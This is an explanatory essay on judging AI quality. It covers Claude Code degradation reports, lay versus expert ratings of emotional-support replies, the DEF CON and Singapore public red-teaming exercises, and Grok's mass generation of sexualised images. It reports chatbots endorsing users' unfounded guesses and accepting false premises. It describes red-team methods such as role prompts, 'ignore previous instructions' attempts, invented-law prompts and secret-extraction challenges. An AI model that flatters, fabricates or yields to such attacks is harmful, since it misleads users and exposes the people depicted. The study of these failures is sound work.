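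The study's limits matter more when it is applied to Claude. It identifies voters by a code derived from their network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office, and one person may count as several. Arena visitors like comparing models and may raise their standards faster than most people. They also judge two answers to a question, whereas a Claude Code user spends hours in a product that may lose track of the work. The data end in August 2024, a year before the first of the Claude episodes. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had become better at noticing flaws.

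### Telling a fault from a higher standard

Real faults and rising standards can both contribute to complaints in the same week, and the Arena study gives a rough idea of their relative size. In early August 2025, Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of those answers had been useless, the share of bad answers would have risen by only 0.8 percentage points, less than half of what one month of rising standards added on the Arena. No satisfaction survey could have detected that. At the end of the month, when the bug affected 16% of requests, it was far too large to mistake for a gradual change in standards.

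A sudden rise in complaints is therefore a reason to suspect a fault, but not proof of one. A new rival or an influx of new users can apparently make an unchanged model suddenly look worse. The share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose by about 5 percentage points when GPT-4o first appeared on the Arena in May 2024, and by nearly 9 during a surge in traffic that August.

Reproducible examples are the most direct evidence of a real fault. A useful report contains the prompt, the answer, the date, the settings and the version of the program, and someone else should run the prompt several times, since one bad answer may be chance. The report may also need to describe the circumstances, because nobody could have reproduced the bug in idle sessions by pasting the last question into a new session. But if a user finds a saved answer from January as disappointing as today's, the user's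 standards have probably risen.

Dated versions let people ask the old and new models the same question and compare the answers blind. Such comparisons are useful because the Arena study found that people were more consistent when choosing between two answers than when judging whether either was acceptable. But a dated version keeps only the model constant. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code's settings, memory and instructions, so two people could use the same Opus 4.6 and get different quality. Running the same task in Claude Code and directly through the API would have helped to locate the problem.

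One model name can even cover two models at once. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an optional setting in which Opus 4.8 answers questions that the newer Claude Fable 5 refuses. With this setting on, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% for Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 55.56% when it counted the refusals as failures. Anyone who compared two such scores without knowing about the setting would think the model had got much worse, even though it had not changed. According to InfoQ, Claude Code users also complained on Reddit that it passes work to the cheaper model Haiku more often than they expected, and that this is visible only in detailed logs.

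To correct for rising standards, a developer can mix answers from an unchanged reference model into the same ratings. Suppose that between January and April, the share of answers users reject rises from 17% to 24% for the product and from 20% to 25% for the reference model, which they cannot tell apart from the product. Changes in the judges or their questions then probably account for five of the product's seven points, leaving two to be explained. In the Arena study, a correction of this kind, based only on other models' votes, cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The study suggests that saved pairs of questions and answers would be an even stricter reference, because their questions would stay the same.

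In September 2025 Anthropic promised continuous tests on the live product, which do not depend on anyone's taste. But in spring 2026 its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problem. Anthropic has since said that more staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt. It will also give any change that might make the model less capable a longer trial and a gradual release.

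Outsiders have started testing too. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a project, prompted by the 2025 postmortem, that gives the newest Claude Code a set of programming tasks every day. Such trackers test the product people use, but small ones give very noisy results. In January 2026, Thariq of the Claude Code team confirmed a fault that had lasted from the 26th to the 28th. At the time, a co-author of the programming benchmark SWE-bench objected that a tracker under discussion seemed to run only 50 tasks, once a day.

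If the model solves about half of the 50 tasks in a daily test, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop, a tester would need roughly 4,400 runs before the change and another 4,400 after it, and each set would take nearly three months of daily tests. The critic's proposal to run 300 tasks five or ten times a day would produce 4,400 runs in two or three days, but would cost much more.

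Comparing scores from different sets of tasks is a worse mistake than running too few tasks. In April 2026, while users were already angry about real faults, a post claimed that a fall in accuracy on the BridgeBench benchmark, from 83.3% to 68.3%, proved Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed". According to BeInCrypto, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft found that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%.

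## Emotional support: what lay raters and experts see in the same answers

Emotional support is a good test of whether ordinary people can judge a chatbot's answers in a field they have not studied. Nobody can test a comforting message by running it, as they can with code when users complain that Claude's coding has got worse. But emotional support has professional standards, and psychologists train for years to tell a reply that helps from one that only feels kind. A survey cited in *When Support Escalates Distress* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly a quarter of American adults use language models for their mental health.

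### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi and colleagues released their study in May 2026 and revised it heavily in September. For the revision, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. AI judges scored nearly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours, and a factor analysis sorted them into three groups of behaviours that tend to occur together.

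Soothe covers calming the person, accepting their feelings and telling them they matter. Reframe covers offering another interpretation, explaining a psychological pattern and disputing the person's view of who is to blame. Endorse covers stating the person's guesses as facts, agreeing with them about who is to blame and intensifying emotions.

Suppose a man tells a model that a friend cancelled dinner because she no longer cares about him. The model could soothe him by saying "It makes sense that you feel hurt," or reframe what happened by saying "She may have had a bad week." It could also endorse his guess by saying "She obviously doesn't care about you," although neither he nor the model knows why she cancelled.

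Endorse had almost no correlation with Soothe (0.04), so warm replies were about as likely to endorse as less warm ones. Psychologists have found a similar mixture in co-rumination, where friends go over a grievance together, feel supported and end up worse off. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be appropriate, though. Someone whose partner hits them may need to hear plainly that this is wrong, and a reply saying so would also score on Endorse.

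### How well the raters agreed

Two clinically trained annotators and 94 American adults, recruited through the paid-research site Prolific, then rated some of the replies.

| Factor | Expert with expert (weighted kappa) | Lay rater with lay rater (ICC) | Lay average with expert average (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

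Quadratic-weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for scores on a scale. It squares the distance between two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance)

If the observed figure is 0.5 and chance would give 2.5, kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.80.

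The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides up the variation in the ratings instead:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

An ICC of 0.08 means that differences between the answers account for 8% of the variation in single ratings. The rest comes from some raters being stricter than others and from noise.

The experts' kappa of 0.80 and the lay raters' ICC of 0.27 are different measures, so they do not show that experts were three times as consistent. The kappa measures agreement between one particular pair of experts, and another pair might have agreed less, while the ICC estimates the agreement to expect between any two lay people in the pool. Both fall when the answers are similar, because small errors then make up more of the variation. But when two people rate every answer, the two measures are usually close, so the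 choice of statistic probably does not explain a gap this large.

Endorse was the hardest factor for both groups. In the May version, the experts' average rating on 20 replies agreed with an AI judge at 0.81 on a similar measure, compared with 0.22 for lay raters. The later figure for agreement between two experts was 0.40, which suggests that the May comparison overstated how reliably experts judge this factor.

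The last column is more favorable to the lay raters than the study's main message. On Endorse, their average agreed with the experts' average about as well as one expert agreed with the other. The comparison favors the lay raters because an average of two experts is steadier than one expert's ratings, but as a group they clearly noticed some of what the experts saw.

Majority voting discarded much of what the lay raters noticed. If two raters in five spot an endorsement, the average score rises, but the majority still votes no. The majority vote caught only 18 of 30 endorsements confirmed by the experts (60%), and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

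### Which replies people preferred

Acting as a friend made the model endorse more, mainly by agreeing with how the person interpreted events and whom they blamed, but the lay raters found the friend, therapist and plain replies about equally helpful and desirable. In the May version, which had 68 lay raters, the average scores ranged only from 0.97 to 1.32 on a scale of 0 to 4, though the study was too small to rule out modest differences. Users seem to have rewarded flattery before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, but these raters neither rewarded nor penalised endorsement, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have had no reason to reduce it.

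The experts' job was to mark what each reply did, whether or not it suited the person. They did not reject any replies, so the study does not show that users liked answers that experts condemned.

Experts may share users' preferences. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), lay participants rated language models' answers above licensed therapists' answers on every quality measured, even when they correctly guessed which was which. A small sample of therapists (23 responses) largely did the same.

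### When averaging helps

Averaging many lay ratings reduces noise but leaves any error the raters share. Suppose a reply deserves a 3 for Endorse on a scale of 0 to 4. An expert's scores and lay raters' scores both average 3, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the expert and 1.5 for the lay raters. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so nine lay raters match the expert, with a typical error of 1.5/√9, or 0.5. A hundred are more accurate than the expert, with a typical error of 0.15.

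Now suppose that lay raters tend to mistake endorsement for support and score the answer one point too low. The typical error of n raters becomes √(1² + 1.5²/n), which is 1.12 for nine raters and 1.01 for 100. It never falls below 1, which is twice the expert's error. The hundred raters would report a score of about 2 with a margin of error of only 0.3, so their score would look precise even though it was wrong.

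Low agreement among lay raters is therefore the easier problem to fix. If one rater has reliability r, the average of n raters has reliability n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r). Averaging about eight lay raters would raise reliability on Endorse from 0.08 to 0.40, and averaging 11 would raise it on Soothe from 0.27 to 0.80. But this formula only predicts how well one lay average would agree with another, and two large groups with the same misconception would agree almost perfectly.

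In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a crowd of paid raters and several AI models judge 200 conversations in which one side described a problem and the other offered support. People, not chatbots, had written the supportive messages. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of 21 questions, and averaging the crowd's ratings did not remove the difference. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions, while experts judge the words.

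In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd raters agreed, but the other three saw validation, understanding and encouragement to say more.

Crowd raters made the same mistake in other conversations. In 48% of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd rater saw validation or understanding, while no expert ever contradicted another in this way. The error rate for each rater is lower. With three independent raters per conversation, the typical number, each would have made the error about one time in five. The comparison also favours the experts, because a conversation counted as dismissive only if the median of their own three scores was in that range. Even so, one in five is a high rate for mistaking a dismissive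 response for a comforting one.

### AI judges

In Kumar and colleagues' study, the AI judge Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts much more than the crowd did. Its median weighted kappa with them was 0.60, about the same as the experts' 0.58 with one another, while the crowd's was 0.33. Gemini was weakest at judging whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions. Its kappa on that question was 0.17, barely above the crowd's 0.12 and well below the experts' 0.35 to 0.51. A developer who checked only the median would overestimate how well Gemini judges that question.

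*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI judges on whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for instance by correcting misinformation or declining to pose as a romantic partner. The study had 468 Prolific workers assess 900 answers, with about five assessments per answer. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.320 between a single worker's score and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 and the human average.

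So o3 predicted the crowd's view better than a typical crowd member did. This makes it a cheap substitute for a crowd, but doesn't show that either is right. When Sturgeon and colleagues looked at disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3. This is weak evidence that o3 was right, because it was applying a scoring guide they had written. They also say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth on these questions.

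An AI judge can also score replies more generously than the public does. In the May version of their study, Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.3 score its own replies, and it rated the friend persona much higher for emotional support than lay raters did. They suspect it treated surface warmth as real validation. The September version used judges that had not written the replies.

### When experts disagree

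Psychiatrists can agree with one another as poorly as lay people do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented mental health messages for safety and quality. They used the same scoring guide, but their ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. Chi and colleagues' untrained raters had reached 0.08 to 0.27. The studies used different answers and scales, so the scores can't show which group agrees more, but they suggest that the question affects agreement as much as the rater's training does. Raters agree more easily on whether a reply states a guess as fact than on whether it is safe.

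The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer can do the most damage, and least about ADHD. Some consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews they described different priorities. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third gave more weight to culture. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 1 because it should have sent the user to a crisis line at once, and another gives it 5 because it kept a frightened person talking, their average of 3 represents neither view. Adding psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still depend mostly on how many psychiatrists with each view the developer had hired.

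Companies already rely on such judgments. According to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025), the experts who rated answers for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with the psychiatrists' lower scores, because raw percentages include agreement by chance. Suppose the experts only had to call each answer acceptable or not. If each expert accepted half the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71–77% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each accepted 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

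Writing down experts' criteria may not be enough to reproduce their judgments. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small language model could reproduce each of nine experts' scores for business proposals, a task that is very different from emotional support but also depends on judgment. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine and better for only one. The experts may rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, or they may have invented tidy reasons afterwards, since they described their criteria only after scoring. The technique used to edit the model may also handle long instructions badly. Judgments that depended on values or outside knowledge were the hardest to reproduce.

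### Who can settle which question

Users know some things that experts can only guess, such as whether a reply made them feel understood. In one set of Kumar and colleagues' conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how well the reply had done this. Across six questions, the crowd's ratings agreed with theirs at a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts' ratings. The crowd may have understood these people better, or both the crowd and the people seeking support may have rated generously. Either way, an expert's judgment that a reply should not have made someone feel understood does not show that the person didn't feel understood.

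But only the person who asked has the authority to say whether an answer was what they wanted. Chi and colleagues told lay raters to imagine that they had written the post, so the raters were guessing at a stranger's needs rather than reporting their own. Surge AI's complaint that casual voters misjudge answers is a good objection when an answer can be factually wrong, as with the cake pans, but a poor one when voters are judging whether an answer was what they wanted.

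| Question | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|
| Did the reply meet the person's need or make them feel understood? | The person who asked |
| Did it ask a question or give advice? | Trained raters, or an AI judge whose scores on that question match theirs |
| Did it state a guess about someone's motives as fact? | Several experts. An average of lay scores can flag replies for them to check |
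| Was it the right reply to someone who may be suicidal? | Clinicians, with each school's scores kept apart, and the developer must then choose openly between them |
| Was the person better or worse off a month later? | Nobody who has only read the reply |

Chi and colleagues examined only the model's first reply and did not measure anyone's mental health, so they cannot say how much harm endorsement does. To find out, researchers have to follow people over time.

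## Public red-teaming at DEF CON and after

At a public red-teaming event, members of the public write their own prompts to try to make a model fail, whereas the lay raters in the emotional-support studies judged answers that researchers had chosen. The best-known events took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Rumman Chowdhury, who helped to organise the first one, had led the Twitter team that ran the company's bias bounty in conjunction with DEF CON.

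### Fifty minutes each

In August 2023 three groups ran the Generative Red Team Challenge: AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; SeedAI, a non-profit that campaigns for wider access to AI; and Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, people tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

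Each person had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to try as many of the 21 challenges as possible. Most challenges asked for a single bad answer, such as a wrong sum, an invented mountain range or a claim that one group of people is worth less than another. In others, participants had to extract a hidden credit card number or persuade a simulated administrator to give them access to a company's network. They could not see whose model was answering. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for judging. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

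The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these conversations, and the judges accepted 2,702. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3%.

If every participant used the full 50 minutes, they tested for a total of about 1,870 hours, close to the maximum that the 50 outside experts could have spent testing GPT-4. The event's hours were spread over 45 times as many people and eight models, so it offered variety rather than depth. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, and more than 60 people came from Greenwood, a historic Black neighbourhood of Tulsa, Oklahoma.

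The testers' varied backgrounds helped most with recognising flaws. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes how Carlos Moreno, who helps run an arts organisation in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, a leading figure in Oklahoma's early history. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing segregation laws. A tester who had never heard of Murray would have seen nothing wrong. Andreas Haupt, a German PhD student, found that the models were more likely to state false things confidently in German than in English.

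The credit card and arithmetic challenges accounted for 23% of all conversations, while false information about citizens' rights accounted for less than 2%. Participants had limited time and were competing for points, so they had good reason to choose challenges that looked quick.

### False premises

The organisers' main finding, published in April 2024, was that an ordinary question containing a false assumption was often enough to make a model produce falsehoods, without any trick. The model would accept the assumption and add more false claims. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy. According to ITPro Today, the chatbot replied that the country had large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer.

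Some well-known tricks worked poorly. In 580 attempts, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions never worked. Prompts that began by giving the model a role worked in 9.8% of 2,413 attempts, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024), while 15.5% of all conversations led to an accepted entry. However, some requests for stories and role-play worked well.

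False premises matter because people also include them in questions by accident. The contestant knew that Qatar was not a great iron producer and could claim points for the answer. A student who believed the premise would get the same answer and become more confident in it. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reproduces the summary of the organisers' final report, includes a warning that innocent users may steer a model towards what they want to hear. The flaw is also hard to block, because a filter cannot easily tell such a question from a normal one. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompts and more about chatbots that confirm people's misconceptions.

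The success rates are easy to misread, and they are now mainly of historical interest because the models of 2023 are long out of date.

| Challenge | Submitted entries the judges accepted |
|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 76% |
| Invented places | 61% |
| False statements about law | 45% |
| Overcorrection for a minority group | 40% |
| Calling some people less valuable | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 20% |

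People submitted a conversation only when they thought they had won, so the table shows how often the judges agreed with them. The 76% in the first row is not the share of sums that the models got wrong. Judging whether an answer excuses forced labour is more open to dispute than checking a sum, so part of the difference between the top and bottom rows may come from the judging rather than from the models.

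The judges disagreed in at least one case. A participant got a model to generate a statement that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some judges thought the statement described only the value of the work, but Chowdhury thought it ranked people, because who gets to become a doctor is not random.

### What came of the first event

The results can't be used to compare companies' models, as most customers would want. The organisers acknowledge in their report that the answers are not labelled by company and that the models were not alike. Some companies entered research models with little safety training, while others entered systems with extra filters. Companies had also been reluctant to take part until the White House became involved. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop that the agreements with them were more constraining than he would have liked.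 People from Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google wrote the report. Cohere and Google both had models in the contest, though the writers said they had worked independently.

It is not known what, if anything, the companies changed as a result. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, in which the organisers announced a later event, says that the first one brought more people into the field but did not uncover unknown flaws or show how to improve the models. It adds that the findings were in a form that companies could not easily use at scale. By that account, thousands of people encountered, recognised and reported flaws, but most of the effort ended with the reports.

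### 2024: attacking the model card

The second event, in August 2024, was "less flashy and more procedural", according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), an article from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Its one target was OLMo, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. Participants had to find errors in the model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs.

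*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. Over two days, 495 participants wrote 200 flaw reports. The judges, from the Allen Institute and its safety partner UL Research Institutes, asked whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card.

The card included statistical claims, such as that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If the true rate is exactly 95%, someone who asks 20 such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.95^20), so one bad answer doesn't disprove the claim. Three or more bad answers would occur in about one in 13 sets of 20 questions, and four or more in about one in 63. With 300 questions, a 95% refusal rate would produce about 15 bad answers. A 90% rate would produce about 30, which would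 be very unlikely to happen by chance if the true rate were 95%.

Even four bad answers in 20 can mislead if the tester went looking for them. If someone asks 20 questions about each of 20 groups, there is a 27% chance that at least one group will produce four or more bad answers, even if the model performs as claimed for all of them. A report on that group alone would look convincing. The organisers guarded against this by recording every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. In several cases, the judges' spot checks found that a participant's data did not support the argument.

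Few people arrived knowing how to build such a case. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reports showed only one example of a known weakness. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for a good single example and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then produced so many single examples of getting past the safeguards that the judges stopped paying for those at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges first rejected his single examples, and again when they stopped paying for them, but he learned to collect broader evidence and left with $2,350. The judges believe he would have given up without the small early payments.

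About one participant in ten earned any money. McGregor and colleagues put the total at $7,400. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, from DEF CON Franklin, a joint project of the conference and the University of Chicago, gives $7,850, shared by 48 people.

### How the winner did it

In an account for CSET, the winner of the prize for best single submission described starting as most people did, by getting past the safeguards once, without at first understanding what else the judges wanted. After talking with an organiser, the winner realised that the target was the model card. The card did not cover legal advice, and the winner remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for research.

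The winner first tried to get OLMo to agree with common mistakes about the law. This worked, but somebody had to read each answer closely to see whether it was wrong. The winner then asked for summaries of laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", and OLMo supplied a bill number and a list of aims. Any summary of an invented law must be false, so a judge needs no legal training to mark it.

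The judges found eight such prompts, with success rates for each, insufficient and asked for 20 different ones. Twenty prompts begin to show how the model handles a whole kind of request, which running one prompt hundreds of times cannot do. Farley similarly writes in *GRT2 Review* that a report succeeded only after he had added nine more prompts, the percentage of wrong answers and the exact claim in the card that he was disputing.

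In 2023, getting a model to invent a single law would have been enough to complete one of the 21 challenges. The extra work in 2024 led the judges to add a warning to the model card during the event that the model's advice could not replace a professional's.

The result is real but limited, because the organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious, and another Allen Institute document, which participants did not see, already ruled out legal advice. The winner had therefore found a gap in the event's documentation as well as a fault in the model. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. The warning should help developers who read the card before building a product, but few people who type a question into a chatbot will ever see a model card.

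While working through the reports, the judges also discovered a fault that no participant could have seen directly. WildGuard was supposed to guarantee a refusal when it detected a harmful request, but at the event it only prompted OLMo to refuse, which made the safeguards easier to get past. Even submissions that earned nothing may have helped the judges find this fault.

Judging the reports took a lot of effort, and McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a small peer review. They could handle 200 reports partly because the participants were hackers with similar interests, and they expect more varied reports from ordinary users. They recommend that a developer consider forbidding any use of a model if it lacks the experts to judge reports about that use.

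### Red-teaming as a policy tool

By then governments had begun to rely on red-teaming. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, mentioned it eight times and required developers of the most powerful models to report their results to the government. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to disclose how they tested those models adversarially. Biden's order defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws, but the definition did not specify how long to test, which flaws to look for or what kind of people should do the testing.

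Feffer and colleagues had found that red-teaming exercises shared no agreed purpose or reporting format. Under such a loose rule, a company that spends an afternoon on easy attacks and one that spends six months on hard ones can both say they have red-teamed their models, so a regulator learns very little from that claim alone.

Cattell reached a similar conclusion after running both DEF CON events. The DEF CON Franklin report printed his criticism under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". He argues that the public cannot properly red-team a model unless someone has clearly written down what it is supposed to do. He would start with the developer's intended uses and limits, then keep a permanent channel open for anyone to show, with statistics, that the model falls short. He does not want to abandon public testing, and thinks hackers who are paid bounties do it very well.

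The 2024 event met part of this criticism, since it had a stated scope and a standard for evidence. The organisers had assumed that the tests behind the model card were sound, but learned from the event that some were faulty and could give false reassurance. They designed their third event around this problem, offering bounties for showing that a test is incomplete or wrong.

### What the public is there for

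All this criticism treats a public event as a way to find flaws, but some organisers have other aims too. In interviews, 28 people who practise AI red-teaming, as professionals, amateurs or teachers, usually described two roles for public feedback. One is to help developers improve a system by giving them examples, data and measurements. The other is to let people examine how a company uses its power and argue about what it should be allowed to do. An event may still succeed in this second role even if it fails in the first by finding no new flaws.

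The second role raises an old question about what citizens can judge. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that nobody has time to form an opinion worth having on every public question. He thought the public could support or oppose those in charge, but should leave the details to experts. The philosopher John Dewey agreed that experts should do the investigating, but argued that they cannot know people's needs unless people tell them. He thought citizens need not do the research themselves, as long as they can judge what it means for their common concerns.

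The DEF CON events support both men's views. Deciding whether 30 bad answers in 300 contradict a model card takes some training, which most participants in 2024 had to get during the event. But statistical training can't settle whether calling doctors more valuable insults everyone else, and Moreno knew better than the developers what an Oklahoma student ought to learn about Murray.

Public oversight also requires someone to be accountable for the results, and the events were weak on this. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that companies let the public test finished systems but not shape those still in development. One community-college student worried that participants in such contests give companies valuable data while making them look generous.

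Other events leaned more clearly towards one role or the other. Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge launched in July 2023, gave developers data they could use by collecting prompts that made image generators fail, with detailed notes on the harm in each picture. In February 2024, an event in Greenwood inspired by the DEF CON contest emphasized cooperation over attacking the models. Participants looked for faults and also tried out what AI could do for them in important areas of Black life.

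The Greenwood event probably reached people whom a hacker conference would not, but one participant felt that almost everyone there was a beginner and that the organisers had asked for too much at once. In an event of a few hours, time spent teaching people leaves less time for finding flaws. A beginner who spends the afternoon learning how chatbots fail benefits from it, but will not also produce 20 prompts with success rates.

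### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

Contests that offer prizes for getting past AI models' safeguards have since grown much larger. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 of them successful, in a month-long contest it ran with the UK's AI Security Institute.

A government exercise in Singapore in January 2026 was much smaller and not open to the public. According to the *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, institutes in 14 Asian countries each nominated five people, including linguists, sociologists and security specialists. In three hours, they tried to make seven simulated applications reveal hidden information, first in English and then in a language of their own country.

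The regulator concludes that protection in English does not carry over reliably to other languages, but its results varied more by kind of attack than its summary suggests. Of the four kinds, one had a success rate of 22% in English and 53% in the regional languages, and another rose from 48% to 59%. The rate for a third hardly changed, and attacks that relied on manners and social customs succeeded less often in the regional languages (26%) than in English (38%). The applications used two fairly small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial chatbots.

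The same prompt also revealed an application's secret on some attempts but not on others. An approach that quickly succeeded in Vietnamese worked less well in Malay, so testing one language besides English is not enough. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges had stopped accepting reports in languages other than English on the second day because they struggled to mark answers in Japanese and Korean. Their reason was understandable, but the rule excluded reports of the kind of flaw that Haupt had found in German a year earlier.

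## Grok's image editing: harm measured by outsiders

The testers at DEF CON and in Singapore had permission to attack the models, and they passed their results to judges. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs, and many used this weakness instead of reporting it. Grok's developer was Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*.

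### From New Year's Eve to the first restrictions

X gave all its users Grok's tools for making and editing images in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reported that users then asked the chatbot to undress real women and children.

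People in the pictures complained, and researchers warned that some of the images seemed to show children. On 9 January 2026 (8 January according to The Decoder), X limited the image tools to paying subscribers. Virginia says in its lawsuit that this "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying users.

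Regulators were already involved. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and the European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January. French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February in an inquiry that also covered Holocaust denial by Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

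### Counting from public posts

Because Grok replied in public, outsiders could collect its pictures and measure the problem without the company's help. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, examined a sample of 20,000 images Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

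If the 20,000 images were a random sample, the sampling error on a share of one half would be only about 0.7 percentage points either way. The definition of "minimal attire" matters much more, because it covers Musk's picture of himself and a user's own holiday photo as well as a stranger undressed against her will. The share of images with a victim was therefore presumably smaller than half. Six of the eight days came before Musk's post, so either people were already using Grok this way on a large scale or most of the sampled images came from the last two days.

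Others estimated the number of images rather than a share. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 images an hour over 24 hours. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The table converts these and two other estimates to images per minute.

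| Who made the estimate | Period | What it covers | Images per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks, a maker of AI-detection software | December 2025 | Nonconsensual sexualised images | About 1 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 112 |
| The New York Times and CCDH | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 139 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | About 190 |

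The figures in the last column cover different periods and kinds of image, so they don't show a rise from 1 to 190. Copyleaks made its estimate in December, before the peak, and counted only images made without consent, which a viewer can rarely establish from the picture alone. Oh's figure covers one day, which may not have been typical. The third estimate leaves out men. AI Forensics' half can't be converted into a rate without the total number of images Grok posted. Its category, minimal attire, also differs from "sexualised", which could include a fully dressed person in a sexual pose. Still, Oh's count and both larger estimates put the rate in early January at thousands of images an hour, which no single complainant could have known.

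The figure for children, 23,000, is the most serious and the least certain. The Decoder reports that about 65% of the images in CCDH's study were sexualised, which implies a total of about 4.6 million images. The figure for children is 0.5% of that total, which would be 100 images in a random sample of 20,000. Chance could easily move that count by 20 either way, which would put the estimate for children anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500.

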